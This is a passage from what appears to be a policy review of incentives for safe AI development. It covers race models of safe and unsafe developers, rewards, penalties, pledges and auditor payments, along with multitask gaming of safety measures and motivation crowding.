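The same reasoning gives two general boundaries. Write *V* for the prize per round of a SAFE race. Developers as a group do better with SAFE when two SAFE developers earn more than two UNSAFE ones:

*V*/2 > (1 − *d*) × *s* × *V*/2, which simplifies to *d* > 1 − 1/*s*

SAFE spreads by imitation when it earns more in an evenly split population. A SAFE developer earns *V*/2 against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer earns (1 − *d*) × *s* × *V* against a SAFE rival and half of that against an UNSAFE one. Adding up each side gives:

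*V*/2 > (1 − *d*) × *s* × 3*V*/2, which simplifies to *d* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, the boundaries are about 33 and 78 per cent.

| Disaster risk | Better for developers as a group | Spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone and argue that a short race needs regulation only there. Above that range, developers choose SAFE to protect themselves. Below it, Han and colleagues argue, enforcing SAFE would sacrifice benefits for little gain.

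The claim about the low-risk zone depends on measuring social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out the public's losses. The claim still holds when other developers in the race share the damage. But if the public lost as much as the developer in each disaster, the lower boundary would fall from 33 to about 17 per cent. If a release enabled a mass-casualty attack, the public would lose far more than the developer, and the boundary would fall close to zero.

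Tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation stable in Scholz's enforcement game, doesn't help when the race is short. A developer that starts SAFE and then copies an UNSAFE rival falls behind in the first round, and the rival wins the prize. Modest fines also do little. In the model, a developer caught playing UNSAFE loses its product income for that round, which is at most 4 points in the simulations, while the prize is worth 100 points a round. New York's fines are similarly small compared with what a developer could gain by winning.

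The dilemma zone also grows with the number of developers, because one UNSAFE developer is enough to take the prize from all the SAFE ones. But if the prize is far away, product income matters more than winning, so SAFE developers do well even at a 60 per cent risk, and the chance of being caught has a real effect.

### Slowing unsafe developers and speeding up safe ones

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, Han and colleagues let SAFE developers reward and punish their rivals. A punisher slows down a rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it. A rewarder lends staff or expertise to a rival that played SAFE, which speeds that rival up. Both slow themselves down to do so.

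Suppose punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the target. If the penalty takes away three quarters of an UNSAFE developer's speed, the upper boundary of the dilemma zone falls from 78 to about 56 per cent under the model's formula. If it stops the UNSAFE developer completely, the boundary falls to 33 per cent and the dilemma zone disappears. The punisher stops too, but this rarely matters once punishers are common, because two punishers who meet have nothing to punish and share the prize.

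Even so, penalties do not always remove UNSAFE conduct permanently. SAFE developers that never punish earn as much as punishers while everyone is SAFE, so their numbers can grow by chance. When few punishers remain, UNSAFE developers can spread again.

Penalties can also over-regulate. If punishing barely slows the punisher but greatly slows its UNSAFE rival, the punisher becomes the faster of the two and wins the race. Punishers then spread even in the low-risk zone, and the developers earn less than they would if all of them went fast.

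Rewards did not over-regulate in any of the simulations. A rewarder gives up some of its own speed to help SAFE rivals, while an ordinary SAFE developer accepts the help and gives none, so rewarders stay rare. In the low-risk zone, UNSAFE developers then displace the SAFE ones, which is the better outcome by the model's measure.

In the dilemma zone, rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, the formula lowers the zone's upper boundary to about 44 per cent, but if the loss and gain are equal, the boundary stays at 78 per cent. Penalties reduced UNSAFE conduct at least as much as rewards did, except where rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more.

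Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties are more effective when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. This advice depends on the model's assumption about welfare. If disasters harm the public, slowing developers down may be worthwhile even where the model treats the risk as low.

The source of the incentives also matters. A regulator is not in the race, so it loses no speed by punishing, and results that depend on that loss do not carry over to it directly. The finding that speed decides short races is more useful for regulators, because a blocked release slows a developer directly, while a fine that it can pay out of current income does not.

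### Why a working threat costs less than a working reward

In the race model, a punisher bears a cost only when it meets an UNSAFE rival, so its costs disappear once everyone is SAFE, which is when a rewarder's costs are highest. The same asymmetry appears in any regime. The law-and-economics scholars Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest compare rewards and penalties on this basis, since a reward that works must be paid but a threat that works need not be carried out.

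A regulator can therefore use a single threat on several developers at once. Suppose that five developers would each have to spend 20 million dollars a year to comply, that the regulator learns of every breach, and that it can afford only one prosecution a year, with a penalty of 90 million. It announces that it will prosecute the first offender in alphabetical order. The first developer on the list knows it will be prosecuted if it breaks the rule, so it complies. The second can predict this, so it knows that it would be the first offender if it broke the rule, and it complies too. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the list, so the regulator never has to prosecute anyone. Paying the five developers to comply instead would cost 100 million dollars a year.

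The example depends on perfect detection and on developers who believe the announcement. A regulator that sometimes mistakes a compliant developer for an offender will sometimes penalize developers even when all of them comply. Each developer also still bears its own cost of 20 million, so a company that can move to another country or lobby for a weaker law has more reason to do so under a threat than under a reward that covers its costs.

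Penalties cost less than rewards in this comparison, but that doesn't rule out combining the two. Han and colleagues also modelled the race with punishers and rewarders together. The result was much the same as with punishers alone, because punishers accept rewards from rewarders without giving any back. This finding applies to incentives that rivals give each other, whereas a regulator could keep paying rewards whatever the developers did.

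*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) varies official rewards and punishments together in a model of false content produced with AI. Three parties each decide whether to cooperate. When reward and punishment are both weak, the system settles into a non-cooperative outcome from every simulated starting point. When both are strong, all three come to cooperate, and do so faster.

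This result supports a large total incentive, but it is not evidence that a mixture is better than an equally large incentive consisting mostly of punishment. In the model's condition for cooperation, the reward *F* and the punishment multiplier *α* appear together as *F* × (1 + *α*). A reward of 1 with a multiplier of 5 gives 6, and so does a reward of 3 with a multiplier of 1. Much as in the compliance condition, this total plus some other gains must exceed the cost of cooperating.

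### Penalties only for broken pledges

A regulator that punishes all risk-taking has to know which zone a technology is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that doesn't require this knowledge. Before the race, each developer may pledge to play SAFE, and the pledge takes effect only if both sides agree. If a developer breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to pledge may play UNSAFE without punishment, but rivals that were willing to pledge then play UNSAFE against it.

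The earlier table shows why this can work. At a 60 per cent risk, two developers that keep their pledges earn 50 points each. A developer that refuses to pledge earns only 30, because its rival no longer plays SAFE. At a 20 per cent risk, two UNSAFE developers would earn 60 each, so developers do better by refusing. Developers therefore decide whether to pledge according to the risk, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate it. In the simulations, pledges reduced UNSAFE conduct in the dilemma zone by more than punishment alone and did not over-regulate in the low-risk zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the two kinds of penalty and shows the same pattern.

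The result depends on binding pledges and on rivals or institutions noticing when someone breaks one. The White House accord has no legal penalty for breaking a pledge, so it lacks what makes pledging credible in the model. California's SB 53 does penalize developers that break their published frameworks. But it requires every large developer to publish one and lets each decide how much to promise, whereas everyone who pledges in the model promises the same thing. A developer that decides whether to pledge based on risk also considers only the risk to itself, so the scheme would leave it free to endanger the public.

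### Do people behave as the model assumes?

*To regulate or not* assumes that developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. In the simplest versions of its model, developers are either always SAFE or always UNSAFE. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a similar race, where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they increased the player's chance of a setback.

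*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour in a race experiment with the predictions of an evolutionary model. Players did not know when the race would end, and the leader won a prize of 100 points. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition. The model predicts that players will mostly be unsafe throughout at 10 per cent, start unsafe and then copy their rival at 60 per cent, and start safe and then copy their rival at 90 per cent. Participants' behaviour did not clearly differ between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions.

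The race itself seemed to matter more. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those who had fallen behind kept making them. A player's first move and the rival's latest move were also linked to later choices. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation, and the players were not running companies. If the patterns hold for developers, a penalty that slows a developer could make it more likely to keep taking risks by putting it behind, an effect that the race model misses.

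Pham and colleagues repeated the game with language models as players. Some of the models could recall the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and they had no common strategy. Such simulations are therefore weak evidence about how a company would respond to an incentive.

The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* questions whether AI development has to be a race. Its examples of cooperation include shared safety tests, joint efforts to find weaknesses in models, and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to share extraordinary profits. A smaller or shared prize would give developers less reason to skip precautions, even without fines or subsidies.

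### Paying for safety reached

Governments could reward developers for what they spend on safety or for the level of safety they reach. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarizes a model of this choice, co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. In the model, developers divide their resources between safety and performance while competing to be first with an advanced technology. An outside party can subsidize safety research, subsidize all the spending of developers certified to reach a set level of safety, or penalize developers that fall short of it.

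The subsidy for certified developers and the penalty can both be much more effective than the subsidy for safety research, in cost and in the safety achieved. This is probably because a developer can claim a safety subsidy for work it would have paid for anyway, as with Arbel's tax credit, and spend the savings on performance. Arbel's credit for customers who buy certified services is closer to the subsidy for certified developers.

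The subsidy must depend on the safety level the developer reaches after receiving the money. If a government subsidized the developers that looked safest, they might become less careful once they had the money. Rivals left out of the scheme might also take more risks to keep up. Developers may welcome severe penalties if these stop rivals from cutting corners, since everyone in the dilemma zone gains when everyone is SAFE.

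All of this assumes that an auditor can judge the true level of safety. In the model, the auditor checks spending plans, which is easier than judging how a finished AI system will behave. If developers can misreport, the advantage of paying for results may shrink or disappear.

### Paying the checkers

*Both eyes open*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, adds private auditors, which also respond to incentives, to the race model. It compares bounties for catching unsafe developers with "vigilant" payments, which every auditor receives but loses if it misses an unsafe developer. The key assumption is that developers see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave.

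In the main simulations, a good auditor catches 60 per cent of unsafe developers and a poor one catches none. Becoming good costs an auditor 1 unit of profit. If developers behave safely only when they face a good auditor, a good auditor paid through bounties has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit. A poor one breaks even, so no auditor invests in becoming good and the developers remain unsafe. With a vigilant payment of 1.2, a good auditor keeps the payment and gains 0.2, while a poor one has to return it and earns nothing, so it is profitable to invest.

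The payment to auditors must cover the cost of becoming a good auditor, and it must be larger if poor auditors sometimes succeed by luck. Each auditor in the model checks two developers in the same race. A poor auditor that caught half of all unsafe developers would catch both a quarter of the time and keep the payment, so the minimum payment would rise from 1 to 1.33 units.

Even with vigilant payments, some auditors do not invest. When all developers act safely whatever the auditor does, auditors can become careless, and unsafe conduct can return. A much larger payment would reduce this problem, but auditors would then also invest where the risks are low and slow down developers in cases where speed is the better outcome in the model.

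The design pays auditors a reward and takes it back if they miss an unsafe developer. The threat to take money back costs little if auditors do their work, but the government must pay every good auditor for as long as the scheme lasts. The government also needs its own way to find the unsafe developers that auditors miss. Otherwise, the vigilant payment becomes a flat fee, which gives auditors no reason to invest. California's new audit laws contain no such payment, since the audited company pays the auditor.

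### How a weak standard can lower safety

Penalties for missing a safety standard can reduce safety if the standard is low and applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a health company, that adapts it for sale. The developer invests in performance and safety first, and then the specialist adds to both. They share the revenue, which grows with performance and with safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

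In the simplest example, the two share revenue equally, and each one's costs rise with the square of what it invests. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The table shows the outcomes under two kinds of rule.

| Rule | Developer's safety | Specialist adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
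| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The standard of 0.4 guarantees the developer that the final product will reach that level even if the developer does nothing. Without the rule, the developer's share of the revenue from safety, minus its costs, is 0.1875. With the rule, this rises to 0.2 if the developer stops investing in safety. The specialist then provides exactly the 0.4 that the rule requires, which is less than the two companies provided without it. In this example, a standard that applies only to the specialist reduces safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5, and raises it if it is slightly above 0.5.

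Setting standards for both companies doubles total safety, and each company's gain from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would like to invest this much without a rule, but neither can trust the other to do the same, and regulation makes their commitments credible. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule can still backfire when the companies negotiate how to share the revenue.

Their proof covers cases where costs follow this squared pattern and the companies would invest something in both safety and performance without a rule. Their simulations suggest that the effect also occurs with other cost patterns. If the market gave the companies no reason to invest in safety, a low standard could not reduce that investment. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and a specialist that can only add safety, although in practice adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. The warning applies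 most clearly to a law that sets a low standard only for companies that use AI. The EU AI Act reduces this danger by placing duties on both general-purpose developers and suppliers of finished systems, but its standards may still be too low.

### Taxing harm when developers and regulators disagree

Economists often recommend taxing a company for the damage it does to others, so that it takes this damage into account. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why such taxes may fail for AI. A developer can release its model to everyone at once, or first to a limited group of users to learn about the risks. The developer tends to be more optimistic about those risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

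A tax on realized harm, which works like full legal liability, gives the right incentives if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose instead that a release would earn 50 million dollars and could cause 1 billion in damage, and that the regulator puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent while the developer puts it at 1 per cent. The developer expects to pay 10 million in tax, so it releases the model, even though the regulator expects 100 million in damage for a gain of 50 million. Raising the tax rate would help in this case, but no rate would deter a developer that sees no risk at all.

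A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate and is due on release, so the developer cannot discount it. The regulator can determine whether the model goes on general sale by charging nothing or taking all the revenue. It is harder to use the tax to set the size of a limited trial before general sale. An optimistic developer expects a trial to go well, so it wants one that is too large. To set the right tax, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is. If it asked, the developer would claim to be pessimistic, because pessimists would pay a lower tax. A single tax rate for all developers makes some trials too large and others too small.

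In the model, the regulator solves the problem by limiting the size of the trial directly, then approving or refusing the full release after seeing the results. This works because the regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk. A subsidy for developers that run a trial of exactly the right size could achieve the same result, so the advantage comes from controlling the trial, which a reward can also do if it is tied closely enough to the required conduct. More than 50 financial regulators use similar supervised trials for new products, which shows that the approach is practical but not that it is optimal for AI.

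The argument assumes that society's view of the risk is correct. If developers are optimistic because they know more, an approval rule will block some useful AI models. The argument also assumes a single developer, so nobody loses a race while a trial is under way. Finally, it assumes that the developer can withdraw its AI model after the trial, which is impossible if the developer has published it for anyone to download.

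## Models of gaming and of lost commitment

Most of the race models assume that someone can see whether a developer is taking precautions. But a regulator usually sees only the reported measure, and the developer chooses how to divide its effort between that measure and the safety it is meant to reflect. Economists worked out much of the theory of this choice in the early 1990s, using teachers, builders and salespeople as examples.

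### Paying for the visible part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed salary would be better, because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

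In the model, a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several tasks. The agent has limited attention, so time spent on one task makes the others harder to do. The principal can measure the results of only some tasks and can tie pay only to those results. Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the common assumption that people do nothing without incentive pay. Up to some limit, their agent works willingly for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the work is divided among tasks.

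One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner wants the work finished on time, which is easy to measure. She also wants care and courtesy, which she can't measure, and without any care the job is worthless to her. For a fixed price, the builder works as many hours as he is willing to and divides them as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for punctuality, he puts all his hours into speed, because only those hours earn him extra money. The best contract is therefore a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

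The result is so stark because speed and care compete hour for hour. In a more general version, again for an agent who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

*α* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of required safety testing is worth 10 points to a regulator, a unit of open-ended investigation is worth 8, and each unit of testing displaces half a unit of investigation. The best reward for testing is then 6 points. If investigation were worth 30, the formula would give −5, so the regulator would do best to discourage the tests. But if the regulator paid for poor results, a developer could fail tests on purpose to collect the payment, so the best workable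 reward would be zero.

Doing one kind of work can also make the other easier. If software built for the required tests helps a developer run its own tests, *k* is negative and the reward should exceed the value of the required tests alone.

The model's case for weak incentives depends on the principal controlling all the agent's rewards. No regulator controls all of a frontier developer's rewards, because the market pays heavily for speed and performance whatever the regulator does. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse the similar case of independent contractors who own their equipment. Ownership already gives these contractors a strong reason to look after the equipment, so the best contract also pays strongly for output, to keep the two in balance. By the same logic, a regulator may need to offer a strong incentive for safety even if its measure of safety is imperfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's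 fast-food example fits this reasoning. Franchisees, who own their outlets, keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit incentive pay. However, the example was chosen to illustrate the theory, and other theories could explain it.

They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. A developer could have one team run the tests that earn the reward, while another team, whose pay doesn't depend on those tests, looks for dangers that no test covers. The two teams would still compete for computing time and for the few people with the right skills.

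The builder who neglects care still finishes on time, but gaming makes the reported result itself misleading. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whose school system caught her in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Their model can include such manipulation as another activity that raises the measure, and the waste it causes is a reason for weaker incentives. In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) describes the resulting prediction that employers will seldom tie pay in complex jobs to explicit measures, because people in those jobs have many ways to shift their effort.

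### Measures that move with the goal

A regulator might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a better measure. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that incentives based on something other than the principal's real goal generally fail to produce the best effort. How badly they fail depends on how far the effort that improves the measure also advances the goal.

Suppose a developer does safety work on two models. On the first, each unit of effort raises the test score by 1 point and real safety by 1 unit. On the second, the developer can train on questions much like those in the test, so each unit of effort raises the score by 2 points but doesn't improve real safety. The cost of effort on each model is half the square of the effort. The regulator pays the same amount per point for both models because it can't tell them apart.

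| Reward per point | Effort on first model | Effort on second model | Safety gained | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1, first model only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, a reward of 1 per point is worse than no reward, although it would be ideal if every point represented a unit of safety. The best uniform reward is 0.2 per point, which achieves a fifth of the benefit possible if the regulator could tell the models apart.

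Goodhart's law is the best-known statement of the general problem. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Baker's result helps to explain why. Before any reward exists, models that refuse the standard dangerous questions may well be safer than others, because their developers trained them to be cautious in general. Once money depends on those questions, the easiest way to score well is to train on the questions themselves. A regulator therefore can't validate a test just by checking that past models with high scores were safe. But the law describes a tendency, and a test that developers can pass only by making the model safer would remain a good measure even as a target.

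Human judgement can supplement a poor measure. An official who talks to a model for an afternoon may notice that it refuses only the exact wording in the test. But the developer must then trust the official to give rewards fairly. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) finds that better objective measures can lead a firm to put more weight on judgement, because they make its relationship with the worker more valuable and so give it more reason to keep its promises. A regulator loses no profit when a developer stops trusting it, so it probably has less reason to keep its promises than a firm does.

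### When faking is cheaper than complying

Gaming adds a third option to the base case of the compliance condition. The developer can spend 5 million dollars on a false report that makes it look compliant. If an audit exposes the report, the fine is 90 million, the same as for openly ignoring the rule. The other costs and fines are the same as before, but the reward is now 12 million, slightly more than the minimum.

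Suppose first that no audit can tell real compliance from false. Ignoring the rule costs 9 million in expected fines. Complying costs 20 million and earns 12 million, a loss of 8 million. Gaming costs 5 million and earns 12 million, a gain of 7 million. The reward makes complying better than ignoring the rule, as the compliance condition requires, but the developer will game the rule because that is the most profitable choice.

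Raising the reward doesn't help, because a developer that games the measure collects it too. With a reward of 50 million, complying would earn 30 million and gaming 45 million. The gap is 15 million whatever the reward, because that is the difference between the cost of real compliance and the cost of faking it.

An audit can close the gap. If it exposes a false report with probability *q*, gaming is worth 12 − 5 − 90*q* million, and complying is at least as good when

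90 × *q* ≥ 15, so *q* ≥ 16.7 per cent

With a claw-back, a developer whose report is exposed pays the fine and also loses the 12 million reward. The condition becomes 102 × *q* ≥ 15, and the threshold falls to 14.7 per cent.

| Chance that an audit exposes a false report | Ignore the rule | Comply | Game, no claw-back | Game, with claw-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9 | −8 | +7 | +7 |
| 10% | −9 | −8 | −2 | −3.2 |
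| 15% | −9 | −8 | −6.5 | −8.3 |
| 20% | −9 | −8 | −11 | −13.4 |

(Figures in millions of dollars.)

At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the reward makes matters worse. Without the reward, gaming would be worth −14 million and complying −20 million, so the developer would openly ignore the rule. The reward leads the developer to game the measure instead, so the regulator pays 12 million and misses a violation it could have seen.

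Under a claw-back, a developer caught faking also loses the reward, so a larger reward makes honesty more attractive. A reward of 60 million with a claw-back would lower the threshold to 10 per cent, but the regulator would have to pay 60 million to every developer that complied. It may be cheaper to design a test that is harder to fake. If faking cost 12 million, it would save a developer 8 million, and an audit would need to expose only 8.9 per cent of false reports.

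If auditors also wrongly accuse 3 per cent of honest developers, complying becomes less attractive, and the auditors must expose 19.7 per cent of false reports to keep developers honest.

The calculation leaves out reluctance to deceive. If a developer's managers dislike faking a report as much as they would dislike losing 6 million dollars, the gap shrinks to 9 million and the threshold falls to 10 per cent. An incentive that removed this reluctance would raise the threshold back to 16.7 per cent, so a regime that crowds out commitment needs better audits.

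### What an incentive reveals

Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, retell the case of a girl in a violin class who began to receive gold stars for time spent practising. She lost interest in difficult new pieces and played easy ones she already knew. The multitask model could explain this as a shift towards the rewarded activity. If that is right, she should return to the harder pieces when the stars stop, but if the stars have weakened her interest in the violin, she may not.

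Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how a reward can have this lasting effect on a rational person. In their model, the principal knows how unpleasant a task is, but the agent doesn't. If the task is unpleasant, the principal offers more because she worries that the agent will refuse. The agent can work this out, and so takes a generous offer as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

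Suppose an engineer gets 8 points of satisfaction from finishing a safety investigation. An interesting investigation takes 4 points of effort and a tedious one takes 10. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she expects to spend 7 points of effort and agrees to do it without a bonus. But if her manager offers a bonus worth 4 points, and she knows that managers do this mainly for tedious work, she concludes that the investigation will take 10. She accepts, because 8 plus 4 is more than 10. The next time someone asks her to do a similar investigation without a bonus, she refuses, because she still expects it to take 10.

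The manager might try to hide the tedium by offering no reward. But the engineer may hear about the work from colleagues or find out in her first few days, and a manager who knows the work is tedious has more reason to fear that she will give up. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect, in which a low reward shows that the principal trusts the agent to be willing. Even so, a higher reward always raises effort in the short term in their model, because no principal would pay more for less effort. The harm comes later, when the reward ends or the agent faces a similar task without one.

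Crowding out of this kind requires a principal who knows something the agent doesn't and offers more when that information is discouraging. Frontier developers generally know more about their models than regulators do, so they can learn little about the work from an official reward. Governments may know more about outside threats, such as who is trying to make a biological weapon. A heavy penalty for not testing for such a threat could then convince a developer that it is serious, which would be crowding in. Inside a company, a manager may know much more than a new engineer. Bénabou and Tirole expect such differences to matter more in new occupations, and safety work on AI models is one.

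An incentive can also reveal what the principal thinks of the agent. A penalty that officials choose for a particular company reveals more about their opinion of it than a law that covers every large developer. This is one reason Ayres and Braithwaite advise beginning with persuasion.

Threats have a further weakness when monitoring is patchy. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a teenager whose parents strictly forbid smoking. The threat works where they might catch him, but where they can't, all he takes from it is that smoking must be tempting. A regulator that threatens severe penalties for breaches it can't detect risks the same result, if developers draw inferences from the threat.

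Comparing people who are offered strong incentives with people who are offered weak ones can make incentives look harmful even when they work, because principals offer the strongest incentives to the people they expect to be least willing to do the task.

### How a reward blurs a good reputation

People also act well because they want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) models what happens to this motive when someone pays for good conduct. In the model, each person wants to contribute to a good cause for its own sake, wants money and cares about reputation, but observers see only the contribution. A reward makes a large contribution weaker evidence of generosity, because the person may have made it for the money.

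When generosity and love of money are unrelated and vary equally across people, observers give a contribution a weight of 1/(1 + *y*²) as evidence of generosity, where *y* is the rate of reward. In the table, which uses invented figures, the average person contributes 4 units for intrinsic reasons, 1 more for each unit of reward, and up to 4 more for reputation.

| Reward rate | Weight as evidence of generosity | Intrinsic motivation plus reward | Reputation | Total contribution |
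|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 20% | 6 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 10% | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 6% | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Small and medium rewards reduce total contributions, and only a reward of 4 does better than none. Incentives backfire over such a range only when people care enough about their reputation. Otherwise, they work as economists usually expect. A fine for contributing too little has the same effect as a reward, because people may then be contributing only to avoid the fine.

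Intrinsic motivation stays at 4 throughout this model and only the reputational motive shrinks, so this isn't crowding out in the strict sense, although the behavior looks the same from outside. Bénabou and Tirole add that the model also describes self-image, since people forget their motives more easily than their actions and judge themselves by what they did. On that reading, an engineer who delayed a launch without any incentive can later remember it as proof of her principles, but she can't be so sure about a delay that earned her a bonus.

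Publicity usually encourages good conduct by making people care more about their reputation. But it can also make observers suspect that people are acting for show, which limits what public praise can achieve. The same suspicion could weaken the effect of safety leaderboards and awards like those Arbel proposes.

### Control and support

The psychological account of crowding out is based on what people feel rather than what they infer. Frey and Jegen argue that people lose intrinsic motivation when they feel controlled by an outside reward or rule, because it reduces their sense of choosing for themselves and suggests that nobody values their own commitment. A reward or rule that feels supportive can strengthen motivation. In one of their examples, a patient kept forgetting her blood pressure medicine despite her doctor's warnings and several emergency visits. She began taking it regularly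 after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best.

In their account, an incentive has two effects. The price effect makes effort more worthwhile, and the crowding effect lowers or raises the person's own willingness. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a week on safety checks that nobody asked for, and that any bonus destroys this willingness completely but buys four hours of checks for every 1,000 dollars. A weekly bonus of 1,000 dollars then cuts the checks from ten hours to four, and the company must pay 2,500 dollars a week to get back to ten. If it later stops paying, the engineer stops doing the checks.

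The theory is harder to apply in advance than Bénabou and Tirole's two models, because the same rule can feel controlling to one person and supportive to another. Without an independent measure of how people see a rule, almost any result would fit the theory. Psychologists have tried to deal with this in experiments by varying how they present a reward.

### When incentives and commitment reinforce each other

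*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) treats these accounts as part of a larger question about how incentives and moral motives interact. Economists usually assume that their effects add together. The paper calls the two substitutes when each weakens the effect of the other, and complements when each strengthens it. Both patterns occur in the 50 experiments it reviews, but substitution, or crowding out, is more common.

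They describe four ways an incentive can change motives. It can reveal something about the person who introduced it, or make people feel less autonomous. It can also suggest what kind of situation people are in, so that those who would have asked what was right ask what benefits them instead. Over time, it can influence which values people learn.

Their account of the Boston Fire Department involves several of these. In December 2001 the department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and cut the pay of firefighters who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and over the following year sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The firefighters may have resented the distrust, or come to see the 15 days as something they were owed. This is an anecdote with no comparison group, so we can't tell from it which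 explanation is right.

Crowding in is more likely when an incentive reflects well on the people who impose it. In some experiments, group members spend their own money to fine others who don't contribute, and the fines support cooperation. Players can see that the person imposing the fine gains nothing directly from it. Fines that frontier developers agreed to impose on one another might reflect well on them in the same way, but rivals would probably suspect a commercial motive.

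Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also distinguish the effect of having an incentive from the effect of its size. If the mere presence of an incentive changes how people see a task, a small one is the worst choice, because it does as much damage as a large one but provides little motivation. If this applies to companies, fines as small as New York's might weaken commitment without deterring much, although the law's disclosure duties could still be worth having.

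Bowles later developed the argument in a book, *The Moral Economy*. In *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on the book, Kranton (2017) reports its conclusion that policymakers can make incentives and social motives reinforce each other if they pay attention to how the two interact. In *Motivation intrinsèque, incitations et normes sociales*, Tirole (2009) discusses how the law can also influence social norms. A legal duty to test AI models might persuade engineers that testing is what decent companies do, even if the fine for skipping it is trivial.

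### What a company's intrinsic motivation could be

The gaming models apply to companies with little change, since they assume only an agent with limited resources that responds to costs and benefits. But the models of lost commitment are about people. Frey and Jegen's account draws on the psychology behind self-determination theory, which Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe as centrally concerned with people's capacity for autonomy. A company can't feel controlled, so if it has anything like intrinsic motivation, this must come from the people in it or from the way they work together.

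The models apply directly to a founder who controls a company and can accept lower profits for the sake of safety. She might take a harsh penalty as an insult, or a reward as a sign that safety is just another line of business. But her influence may shrink as investors put in more money, and the company's commitment could then fall even without regulation.

Employees matter because they decide how hard to look for problems and can leave. They rarely deal with a regulator, so they experience its incentives through their managers. Managers could respond to a tax credit for safety research by giving the safety team more staff and more freedom to choose projects, or by making it log every qualifying hour. In Frey and Jegen's terms, the first response would be supportive and the second controlling, even though the law is the same.

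Culture includes habits about who can stop a launch and whose objections managers take seriously. A company can lose these habits even if nobody cares less about safety. If a new law leads the company to hand safety to a compliance department, engineers may reasonably conclude that safety is no longer their job. The law could also have the opposite effect, because an engineer who can point to a legal duty has a stronger argument against an impatient manager.

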